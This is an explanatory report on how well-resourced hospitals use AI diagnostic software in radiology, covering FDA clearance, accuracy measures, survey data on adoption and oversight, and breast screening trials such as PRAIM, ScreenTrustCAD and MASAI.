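# Collaborative AI diagnostic tools in medical imaging at well-resourced hospitals, and why they remain rare

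## How a hospital reads scans and what working with AI means

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements. Radiologists are doctors who specialise in interpreting these images. Most medical AI is made for radiology. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical software in the United States, had authorised 1,430 AI devices. Its radiology panel had reviewed 1,094 of them, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

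Hospitals can use the same AI software in very different ways. In the most demanding arrangement, the AI contributes to a diagnosis, a radiologist also examines the scan and can overrule the AI, and the hospital records and studies their disagreements. Software used this way is a collaborative diagnostic tool. It is an open question how many large hospitals work like this, and whether their incentives favour speed over continuous human oversight. Such oversight means that a doctor checks every scan and the hospital keeps checking the software for as long as it is in use.

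### One chest CT, from order to signed report

In a hypothetical case, an oncologist orders a routine follow-up chest CT for a man who was treated for bowel cancer. The man feels well, and nobody knows that he has a blood clot in an artery of his lung (a pulmonary embolism) and a small nodule growing nearby.

El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, divide the route a scan takes into nine stages and find AI research on all of them, mostly on the later ones. At the first stage, when a doctor orders the scan, software can read the patient's record and suggest which examination fits the complaint. In one deployment covering 266,029 outpatient orders, the share that doctors entered in structured form rose from 34.6% to 67.3%, though nearly half still received no score for appropriateness. Other programs handle billing codes or predict which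 patients will miss their appointments.

At the scanner, staff choose the settings and position the patient, and AI can help with both. It can also remove noise from the images, which allows a lower dose of radiation. El Rai and colleagues point to a risk that most studies cover unevenly: smoothing can blur a faint lesion, and software that synthesises image detail can produce tissue that looks plausible but is wrong. If smoothing removes a nodule from the image, the radiologist can't see it and so can't overrule the AI.

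The finished images go to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the software that stores and displays the hospital's scans. The scan also joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist, and is placed near the back because the order was routine. This is usually when diagnostic AI analyses a copy of the images. If it detects a probable clot, it moves the scan up the queue.

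How much AI prioritisation helps depends on how long scans would otherwise wait. El Rai and colleagues report that at one hospital, among cancer patients with unsuspected clots, it was associated with a fall in the median time to diagnosis from 7,714 minutes, more than five days, to 87 minutes. The share of clots that radiologists missed fell from 44.8% to 2.6%. When doctors already suspect a clot and order a dedicated scan, the wait is shorter, so prioritisation can save less time. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a deployment on such scans in which the mean time to a report for patients with clots fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. It also cites a simulation in which average waits for critical findings fell but the longest wait could grow, as would be expected if scans that the software wrongly passes over are read after the ones it flags. El Rai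 and colleagues found no randomised trial across several hospitals, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

A radiologist then opens the scan, scrolls through the slices and compares them with last year's. AI can mark suspicious spots, take measurements or line up the old images with the new. The radiologist dictates a report, ending with a conclusion called the "impression", and signs it. AI can draft the report, or check the radiologist's own text against the image findings and raise an alert only when the two conflict. After the oncologist receives the signed report, software can track whether the recommended follow-up scan takes place.

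### Kinds of tool

Detection software marks places that may be abnormal and leaves the radiologist to decide what they are. On the invented patient's CT, it might circle the nodule. A recent example for X-rays is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which "detects and localizes" suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Diagnosis software estimates what a finding is, for instance by scoring how likely a nodule is to be cancer. Some products do both. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA will not treat the two jobs as interchangeable, since they need different methods of testing. That seems right, because a program could find nearly every nodule and still be useless at telling which ones matter.

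A triage tool moves suspicious scans up the worklist. The definition in the FDA's *Product Classification* allows it to prioritise scans and notify staff, but not to give any other information from the image analysis. An alert about a patient's suspected clot therefore prompts the radiologist to look sooner but does not provide a diagnosis. A scan without an alert may still be abnormal. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reports that one such product, cleared in November 2026, covers nine findings on CT of the abdomen and pelvis.

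Some AI software measures structures in a scan. The FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes products such as Rapid Aortic Measurements. Measurement errors can affect care, even though a number can look more neutral than a diagnosis. If software overstates the growth of a nodule, for example, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy.

Draft reports are the newest and broadest kind. The software writes the full text, and the radiologist checks, edits and signs it. Harrison.ai's version works from the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026). A draft gives the radiologist a page of statements to check, including every statement that some organ looks normal, while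 a detection mark gives only one thing to check. The FDA has not cleared Harrison.ai's product. Its "Breakthrough" designation brings priority review but not permission to sell. In August 2026 the agency was still asking for views on how to regulate generative AI devices (FDA, 2026).

### What FDA clearance establishes

Of the 1,430 authorised AI devices, 1,376 came through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) explains that this means the same intended use, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new kinds of safety question. The manufacturer must still provide evidence. For triage software, the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* requires test results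 on diagnostic accuracy and on triage effectiveness (for example, whether doctors get to urgent scans sooner), with margins of error and breakdowns by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. According to Carey, the FDA reviewed several years of cleared applications for one type of detection or diagnosis software and found that it had put every one on hold at some point, in each case partly because of the testing methods or results.

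A hospital that buys a cleared tool knows that it met a standard for a stated use on the manufacturer's test data, but not whether it will do as well on the hospital's own scanners and patients. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that many AI devices undergo mainly retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments."

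Clearance also does not show that a device leaves patients better off. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reported a study that found evaluations of patient outcomes for only three of more than 1,300 cleared devices. The other devices may still help patients, but a hospital that wants to know will mostly have to find out for itself.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

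Manufacturers usually describe accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. Suppose a tool that looks for lung clots has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 routine follow-up scans, 20 of which show a clot. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
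|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| AI does not flag it | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool finds 18 of the 20 clots. Yet of the 67 scans it flags, only 18 show one. That share, 27%, is the positive predictive value, and it is the figure that a radiologist lives with, since nearly three alerts in four are false. It depends on how common the disease is (the prevalence) as well as on the tool:

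PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same tool's alerts are more often correct in an emergency department, where doctors order the scan because they suspect a clot. If 200 patients in 1,000 have one, the tool flags 180 of them and 40 of the 800 who do not, so its positive predictive value rises to 82% even though the software is the same. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the share of a tool's alerts that are false will match the share at another hospital. For the same reason, El Rai and colleagues warn that a tool developed where a disease is common may need a new alert threshold where it is rare.

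Accuracy alone is misleading here. The tool in the table classifies 949 of 1,000 scans correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 980 right.

### Four tests of a collaborative tool

The case for using a radiologist and an AI together is that they make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. The radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the AI misses. If the two sets of misses were entirely independent, only one nodule in 200 would escape both. Real errors overlap, so the gain is smaller, and it only appears if the radiologist keeps the AI's correct marks and throws out the false ones. Whether that happens depends on how the hospital sets up the work. Four tests follow from the definition of a collaborative tool:

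1. A radiologist examines the scan itself, as well as the AI's output.
2. The AI's output is visible in time to affect the decision, and the radiologist can overrule it.
3. The hospital records the disagreements.
4. The hospital measures the tool's performance for as long as it uses the tool.

Tests 1 and 2 describe oversight of each scan, in which a qualified doctor examines every scan and decides whether to accept the AI's output. Tests 3 and 4 describe oversight of the tool, in which the hospital itself tracks the AI's performance and can correct or withdraw it. Three invented hospitals show how one kind of oversight can exist without the other.

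At one hospital, a triage tool sends an alert about a possible clot. The radiologist opens the scan early, sees no clot and moves on. Oversight of each scan is intact, because a doctor has examined it and overruled the AI. But the hospital logs neither the alert nor the radiologist's verdict. If false alarms doubled next month, the radiologists might notice, but nobody could measure the increase. This hospital fails tests 3 and 4.

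At another, software drafts the report on a chest CT, and the radiologist signs it a few seconds after it opens. On paper a doctor has approved the result. In practice nobody can examine a chest CT in that time, so the hospital fails test 1, and the right to overrule the AI means little. The records may even mislead. If the hospital counts edits to drafts as disagreements, a radiologist who changes nothing makes the software look nearly perfect. (Speed alone is weaker evidence on a plain X-ray, which an experienced reader can sometimes clear quickly.)

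The last hospital uses AI as a second reader. The radiologist examines the CT and records a conclusion before seeing the AI's marks. The radiologist may then revise the conclusion or reject the marks, and the system stores both versions. Every month a senior radiologist reviews the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, checks them against biopsies and later scans, and reports to a committee that can change the alert threshold or switch the tool off. This arrangement passes all four tests. It might still fail to improve anyone's health, since the tests establish only that a collaboration exists and that the hospital would notice if it went wrong. Other ways of dividing the reading between the radiologist and the AI can pass too.

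Tests 3 and 4 are useful even when a radiologist looks at every scan, because the radiologist may not notice that a tool is failing. Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review, arguing that radiologists "readily" detect changes that affect safety. The FDA rejected the petition in April 2026. According to Carey, it reasoned that the truth about an individual patient is often unknown when the radiologist reads the scan. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell a correct AI mark from a false one without a biopsy. The RSNA (Radiological Society of North America), which opposed the petition, said that radiology AI may fail silently, through a missed finding or a scan in the wrong place in the queue.

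The FDA has the stronger argument, because some failures only show up when someone compares many cases with what later happened to the patients. Radiologists' errors in using a tool can also be impossible to detect from a single scan. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of the radiology technology company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if a radiologist accepts a tool's result 99 times in 100 when it is only 95% accurate, "we go talk to that rad". Kottler is right to be concerned, since at least four of those 99 accepted results must be wrong.

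### What "well-resourced" means

All this counting takes staff and money. In this report, a well-resourced hospital is a large teaching hospital or hospital system with its own imaging IT staff and specialist radiologists. The American College of Radiology, which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, told the FDA in *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) that US providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. It wrote that large institutions "may be able to absorb" the work, while most practices will have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. The College offered no measurements, and it was arguing for stronger safeguards. Still, if sustained collaboration is rare even at well-resourced hospitals, a lack of resources alone will not explain why.

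## Counting the hospitals that do it

Published figures on AI use in radiology vary widely. In 2025, 75% of UK radiology departments used AI, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. In an international survey by Everlight, a company that reads scans remotely for hospitals, 57% of radiologists said they did not use AI routinely, as reported in HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* (2025). In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues searched US insurance claims for 2018 to 2023 and found AI software in the care of 8,272 patients out of nearly 16 million, about one in 1,900. These figures can all be right because they cover different things: departments, radiologists and patients. None of them is a count of hospitals that pass the four tests of a collaborative tool.

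### Why the rates differ

Suppose a department has 20 radiologists and reports 100,000 scans a year. Its only AI product marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans, and one radiologist uses it on 500 scans a year. A survey of departments would count this one as an AI user, a survey of radiologists would count one user and 19 non-users, and a count of scans would show AI used on 0.5% of them. If the radiologist stops using the product before its licence expires, the head of department may still report that the department uses AI.

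What counts as "use" also varies. The Royal College's 75% includes AI that draws up staff rotas. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* reports that, in a 2022 survey of US hospitals, 44% used AI imaging tools for clinical purposes, but only about a quarter used tools that they identified as FDA-cleared. Most of the difference comes from hospitals that did not specify their tools' regulatory status.

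The count also depends on who answers. Before that survey, Pew's research firm interviewed 28 hospital staff referred by Pew, half of them from hospitals with 500 beds or more. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Methodology* reports that the interviewers learned of 25 hospitals using AI imaging tools, close to 90% and twice the survey's rate.

Low response rates cause a similar problem, since people who use AI are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. For *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology*, Becker, Kotter and colleagues (2022) sent a survey to 27,700 members of the European Society of Radiology, and 690 responded. Of those, 40% had used AI in clinical work. The researchers thought their respondents probably had a special interest in AI, and warned against reading the figure as the true proportion in Europe.

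### Owning a tool

The UK census is the most solid of these surveys, because the clinical director of every radiology department answered it. The 2025 figure of 75% is up from 69% in 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. But much of this AI has no part in a diagnosis. 58% of departments used AI to support image interpretation, 41% to acquire images (perhaps an underestimate, since staff may not notice AI inside the scanner), 26% to prioritise scans and 11% to draft reports. A collaborative tool has to contribute to a diagnosis, so 58% is a better starting point than 75%. Use also varied widely within the UK. Every hospital in Northern Ireland used AI in some way, compared with 38% of health boards in Scotland.

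US figures are patchier. Wintermark, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments*, found that 81% of departments specialising in the brain and spine reported using AI, mostly for stroke. In *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a survey of 43 US health systems, 90% of those answering had deployed imaging AI "in at least limited areas". A health system can run dozens of hospitals, and one tool in one of them would count as deployment. Among 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, about 47% had implemented AI for detecting breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. Such surveys may draw few replies. A separate one in May 2024, reported in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (2026), was answered by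 162 of the society's 2,264 members.

Two older surveys show how little AI a hospital counted as a "user" might have. In Pew's survey, 82% of the hospitals with FDA-cleared tools had only one or two. *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands* (van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues, 2023) found 68 implementations across 23 departments in 2022, about three each. Of the 69 Dutch departments surveyed, 33 replied and 23 of those used AI, so the national rate could have been anywhere from 33%, if none of the departments that didn't reply used AI, to 86%, if all of them did.

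| Survey | When | Who answered | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists | From September 2025 | Clinical directors of UK radiology departments | 100% | 75% of departments use AI |
| Wintermark and colleagues | Published 2026 | US neuroradiology departments | Not in the abstract | 81% of departments use AI |
| Everlight, via HealthExec | Reported 2025 | 708 radiologists in 50 countries | Not reported | 57% do not use AI routinely |
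| Pew Charitable Trusts | May to August 2022 | 491 US hospitals | 15.8% | 44% of hospitals use imaging AI |
| van Leeuwen and colleagues | Spring 2022 | 33 Dutch departments | 48% | 70% of respondents use AI |
| Becker and colleagues | January to March 2022 | 690 radiologists in 44 countries | 2.5% | 40% have used AI in clinical routine |

Better US data may be coming. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) listed image interpretation among possible uses of AI. In its next questionnaire, the American Hospital Association (2026) asked which of two imaging tools were in routine use, "not in piloting": software that flags bleeding in the brain on a head CT, and software that flags a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. The answers do not appear to be public yet.

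The 71% often cited as the share of US hospitals using AI refers to predictive software built into patient record systems, so it can't be used as a count of imaging AI. The figure comes from a federal analysis of the association's 2024 data. ASTP, the government's health technology office, gives predicting readmissions as an example of what the software does, and its breakdown of uses for 2023 and 2024 has no category for imaging (ASTP, 2025). The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine polled hospital imaging managers in autumn 2025 and received 93 replies from a panel of about 500, but SIIM (2026) reported their preferences and obstacles, not how many had AI. Pew's 44% therefore seems to be the latest general figure for imaging AI in US hospitals, though it is four years old and almost certainly too low by now.

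### Using it routinely

Everlight asked directly about routine use, and the answers are hard to reconcile. In the UK, 61% of radiologists reported using AI, yet most of the National Health Service (NHS) staff in the survey did not use it routinely, even though many knew their workplace had it. Many of the radiologists may use it only occasionally, or those outside the NHS may use it more. Reported use ranged from 67% in Australia to 24% in Ireland, so the overall figure of 57% depends heavily on how many radiologists replied from each country.

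Insurance claims don't depend on anyone's memory or enthusiasm, because each one records a service to a particular patient. Zhang and colleagues counted 335 uses of AI software in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023. But claims only show the use of AI that has its own billing code. Three-quarters of the uses were a single test, which estimates from a heart CT how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. The codes covered software for analysing heart tracings and eye movements, but none for flagging lung clots or bleeding in the brain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed tools that hospitals install on their own systems, as they do with a great deal of radiology AI. They also divided by all eligible insured adults, whether or not they had a scan. The figure of one patient in 1,900 is therefore a minimum, and probably far below the true rate.

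Stroke software is easier to track because in October 2020 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying hospitals a temporary supplement for it. Among hospitals in the purchasing group Vizient, the number using the supplement's billing code rose from 63 in the last quarter of 2020 to 130 in the second quarter of 2021, AuntMinnie reported. *Hospital resources, not patient factors, drive stroke AI adoption* (Iversen, 2026) covers 2,116 Medicare patients who needed clot-dissolving treatment at 1,076 hospitals between October 2020 and December 2023. Hospitals billed for AI in 14.8% of these cases. The share peaked at 21% in 2022 and fell in 2023, as the code was being phased out.

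That fall is weak evidence that hospitals stopped using the software, because a hospital could stop billing for it and still use it. The 14.8% is a share of patients, with about two patients per hospital, so it doesn't show how many hospitals had the tool. A bill also doesn't show that a radiologist looked at the AI's output before deciding.

### Recording disagreements and measuring performance

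On the last two tests, the numbers nearly run out. Becker and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Of their respondents, 185 had used AI for diagnosis in routine work, and they answered as follows:

- 82 (44%) said that someone recorded discrepancies between the software and the radiologist. Another 89 said no, and 14 skipped the question.
- 63 (34%) said that someone regularly compared the software's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.
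- 56 (30%) said that someone regularly compared it with the final diagnosis in the patient's record.

Comparison with the final diagnosis is the most demanding check, because comparison with the radiologist assumes the radiologist is correct. At most 56 of the 185, or 30%, could have reported both a record of disagreements and regular checks against the final diagnosis. The published totals do not show how many reported both, and the number could be much smaller.

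Even 30% is probably too high. Just over half of the respondents with AI experience worked at academic institutions, and Becker and colleagues suggest that research projects may explain some of the checking. That checking may stop when the projects end. The figure could also be too low, because a radiologist who doesn't know that a colleague in IT compiles a monthly accuracy report would answer "no" for a hospital that does measure performance.

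The survey also didn't establish whether "recorded" meant entered in a searchable database or just noted in one patient's file, for example. One radiologist told the Royal College that AI slowed the reporting of acute stroke scans because the radiologist had to check its output, often judged it wrong, and then had to explain the disagreement in the report. That explanation records an override, but a hospital can't learn much from it unless someone collects and counts such explanations.

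Pew asked about monitoring in 2022, and about two-thirds of hospitals with FDA-cleared tools reported at least occasional checks. Its published results don't cover how often radiologists overruled the AI or whether anyone tracked this.

The surveys also provide little information about how radiologists read scans with AI. A clinical director's report that AI is used for image interpretation doesn't show whether radiologists examine the scan properly or accept the AI's marks at a glance. Some of the diagnostic users in Becker and colleagues' survey chose "primary interpretation", which the paper describes as "potentially replacing the radiologist". Those uses might fail the first test.

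It would be meaningless to multiply the share of UK departments with AI for interpretation by the shares of users who record disagreements and who check final diagnoses. The UK figure describes departments in 2025, while the other two describe a small, self-selected group of radiologists across Europe in 2022. Multiplying would be wrong even within one sample, because a hospital that records disagreements is probably more likely than others to measure accuracy too.

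### Large and teaching hospitals

Well-resourced hospitals own more AI. In Pew's survey, 54% of hospitals with more than 100 beds used imaging AI, compared with 35% of smaller ones. Teaching hospitals also used it more than other hospitals, at 54% compared with 42%. The 100-bed cut-off is low, so the larger group includes many ordinary hospitals as well as the big teaching centres.

In the Medicare stroke analysis, billed use of AI was most common at hospitals with 1,000 beds or more and at comprehensive stroke centres, which treat the most complex strokes, according to AuntMinnie's *Hospital resources tied to AI adoption for stroke detection*. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a bill for AI were 1.5 times as high at comprehensive stroke centres. Patients' age, sex, race and stroke severity made no significant difference, but hospitals serving more deprived areas were less likely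 to bill for the software.

These findings concern only ownership and billing. None of the surveys compares large and small hospitals on whether they record disagreements and check final diagnoses. Becker and colleagues' sample leaned academic, which suggests that academic departments may do more of this, but they did not publish the answers by type of institution. Teaching hospitals have the staff to review disagreements, but they also have more tools to review and more competing projects, so they may not lead in studying AI as they do in buying it.

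### Is it rare, or only unmeasured?

Owning diagnostic AI is not rare. More than half of UK departments have some, and partial US figures suggest a similar pattern. The evidence on daily use is too muddled to tell whether it is rare.

There is a reasonable case that full collaboration is unmeasured rather than rare. Surveys have mostly asked about purchases, so hospitals have had few chances to report anything else. A hospital that reviews its disagreements every month has little reason to publish them, and some reason not to, since they record errors by its software and its doctors. Many do report such practices when asked. Of those asked by Becker and colleagues, 44% said that someone recorded discrepancies. According to Healthcare Dive, 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI of any kind reported some evaluation or monitoring after introducing it.

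The 79% figure is not about imaging, and "some evaluation" can mean a single check. The European answers come from a group that probably leaned towards enthusiasts and researchers, and even there no more than 30% could have combined a record of disagreements with regular checks against final diagnoses. If the group leaned the way Becker and colleagues suspect, the share among ordinary users was lower. This is thin evidence that full collaboration was a minority practice among European users in 2022. It does not show whether the share in large hospitals today is 2% or 20%, and only 2% would be rare. The surveys support only the narrower claim that few hospitals are *known* to work this way.

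A better count would require asking each hospital all four questions about the same tool. The American Hospital Association's 2026 questionnaire comes close. It covers routine use of the head-bleed tool, and whether hospitals have evaluated accuracy on their own data and monitored their software after introducing it. But the evaluation questions cover all of a hospital's predictive models together, so a hospital that monitors its sepsis predictor closely and ignores its head-bleed tool could truthfully answer "some models". The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that helps practices monitor their imaging AI. A list of its active members would give a minimum count, because it would leave out hospitals that do the monitoring on their own.

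## Dividing the reading between radiologist and AI

Two hospitals can use the same AI product, have a radiologist read every scan, and still catch different errors. Much depends on whether the radiologist forms an opinion before or after seeing the AI's output, and on what happens when the two disagree. The best evidence comes from breast screening, which has by far the largest trials.

Screening programmes invite healthy women for regular mammograms (breast X-rays). In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read each one, which is called double reading. Doubtful cases go to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. About five or six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. Cancers that come to light between screenings, called interval cancers, tend to be more dangerous, so a good programme has few of them.

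Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time for the few extra cancers it finds, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings.

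### Triage only

A triage tool flags scans for the radiologist to read sooner but doesn't mark the images, so the radiologist reads them as usual. This can prevent a dangerous delay, but it does little about lesions the radiologist overlooks, unless the flag prompts a closer look. Triage also makes unflagged scans wait longer and can lead radiologists to relax when reading them. Radiologists still have to read every scan, and false alarms interrupt their other work.

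Sweden's MASAI trial gives an idea of how well AI can sort a screening queue. Its software, Transpara, labelled roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms "extra high risk". Among the first 40,000 women in the trial's AI group, Lång and colleagues found that the 490 scans with this label contained 136 of the 244 cancers. A clinic that read those scans first would quickly reach more than half of the women with cancer. The other 108 cancers would be spread among the remaining 39,500 or so scans.

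### AI output on the screen from the start

In this arrangement, the radiologist opens the scan with the AI's marks already on it. A mark can keep the radiologist from missing a small lesion, but the radiologist also has to check every false mark and may search the unmarked areas less carefully. Detection software from before modern AI increased false positives and costs. Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening "could ultimately not be justified".

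Newer software does better. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spanish study of 11,998 women that added AI support to double reading. Radiologists found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women on mammograms, compared with 5.7 in a matched group screened before the AI was introduced. Recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%, and radiologists did as many readings as before. Because the study compared its results with those of past patients, its evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's.

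This arrangement also leaves the poorest record of disagreements. When a radiologist's report matches an AI mark, nobody can tell whether the radiologist would have found the lesion without the mark. The hospital can count the marks that radiologists rejected, but not the errors that marks prevented or caused.

### AI output after the radiologist has answered

A radiologist who has to assess a scan before seeing the AI's output can't rely on it. Germany's PRAIM study used a version of this approach at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. The software, Vara MG, showed no marks during the first look. If a radiologist called a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert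 then showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. The researchers called this the "safety net".

In the 260,739 screenings with AI support, radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls found cancer, compared with about one in seven of all recalls in the AI group. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and one suspicious reading was enough for a consensus discussion. In more than half of the AI group, only one of the two used the AI, so the other may have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway. Eisemann and colleagues' claim that these cancers would otherwise have been missed is therefore probably too strong.

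The alert can catch a cancer that the radiologist missed, but it can't stop the radiologist from recalling a healthy woman, because it never appears when the radiologist is already suspicious. It can also cause unnecessary recalls, and 337 of the 541 recalls ended without a cancer diagnosis. The alert adds little reading time overall because it appeared on fewer than one scan in 100. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans that triggered it, compared with 30 seconds on scans that the AI left unclassified.

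Because the system saves the radiologist's first answer as well as the final one, the hospital can list disagreements with little extra work. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the researchers plan to find out which of these were missed chances to detect a cancer.

PRAIM did not test this arrangement alone, because the software also tagged 59% of the AI group's mammograms as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and still found 20 cancers among them. The tag may have saved time, but the study could not time readings without AI, and easy scans are quick to read anyway. Seeing a tag before reading a scan can also make a radiologist less careful, a problem the delayed alert avoids.

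The overall result depends on heavy statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI, and some used it for the mammograms tagged "normal" before switching to their old software for the rest. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After adjustment they were 6.7 and 5.7, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The raw recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4 without), but the adjusted rate was slightly lower (37.4 against 38.3). The adjustment held up in several checks, but random assignment would have made it unnecessary. The 2025 results also don't cover interval cancers, which take two or three years to emerge.

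### AI as one of two readers

At Capio St Göran hospital in Stockholm, AI has replaced one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. The hospital first tested the idea in a trial called ScreenTrustCAD. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report on 55,581 women screened between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and the AI, Lunit's Insight MMG, read every mammogram without knowing each other's answers. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists could see the AI's score and marks. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found:

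| Readers | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI alone would have detected 246 cancers. Replacing the second radiologist with AI would have found 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, but lost eight that only the second radiologist caught.

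The AI also raised many false alarms, but radiologists dismissed most of them in the consensus discussion. The AI flagged 1,898 mammograms that neither radiologist had flagged. The consensus radiologists recalled only 87 of the women, and 19 of those (22%) had cancer, compared with 15% of the recalled women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. A later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), also found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had.

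This filter may work differently in routine use. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the consensus radiologists leaned towards dismissing a scan because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. With AI as one of the two readers, only one colleague would have read the scan before the consensus discussion. The trial's results also don't show how many of the 1,811 dismissed scans contained a real cancer, and the design can't compare interval cancers between the reader combinations because the same women went through all of them.

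The hospital adopted the arrangement in June 2023. It invites about 80,000 women a year, and at least three-quarters attend. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* (2026) that recalls then fell by 26%, cancer detection rose by 12.2%, and radiologists no longer had to work evenings and weekends. Patients' waiting time fell from five or six weeks to zero, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*.

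These figures come from conference talks by Karin Dembrower, the department's head physician and first author of the trial's 2023 paper. They compare the service before and after the change, so a different mix of patients or staff could explain part of the improvement. They also vary. A Lunit page based on a 2024 talk reports 15% more cancers detected and 11% fewer recalls after one year.

Capio is still a strong candidate for the lasting collaboration that the surveys failed to find. A radiologist reads every mammogram, disagreements are routinely discussed, and the department has kept measuring recalls and detection. It is less clear whether anyone checks which women later developed cancer after their AI flags were dismissed.

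### AI decides whether one or two radiologists read

The MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up about 7% of the group. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the images before turning on the AI's marks, which were available for scores of 8 and above.

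| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The screening and workload figures are from Hernström and colleagues. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and only seven more women had a false alarm. The last three rows are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

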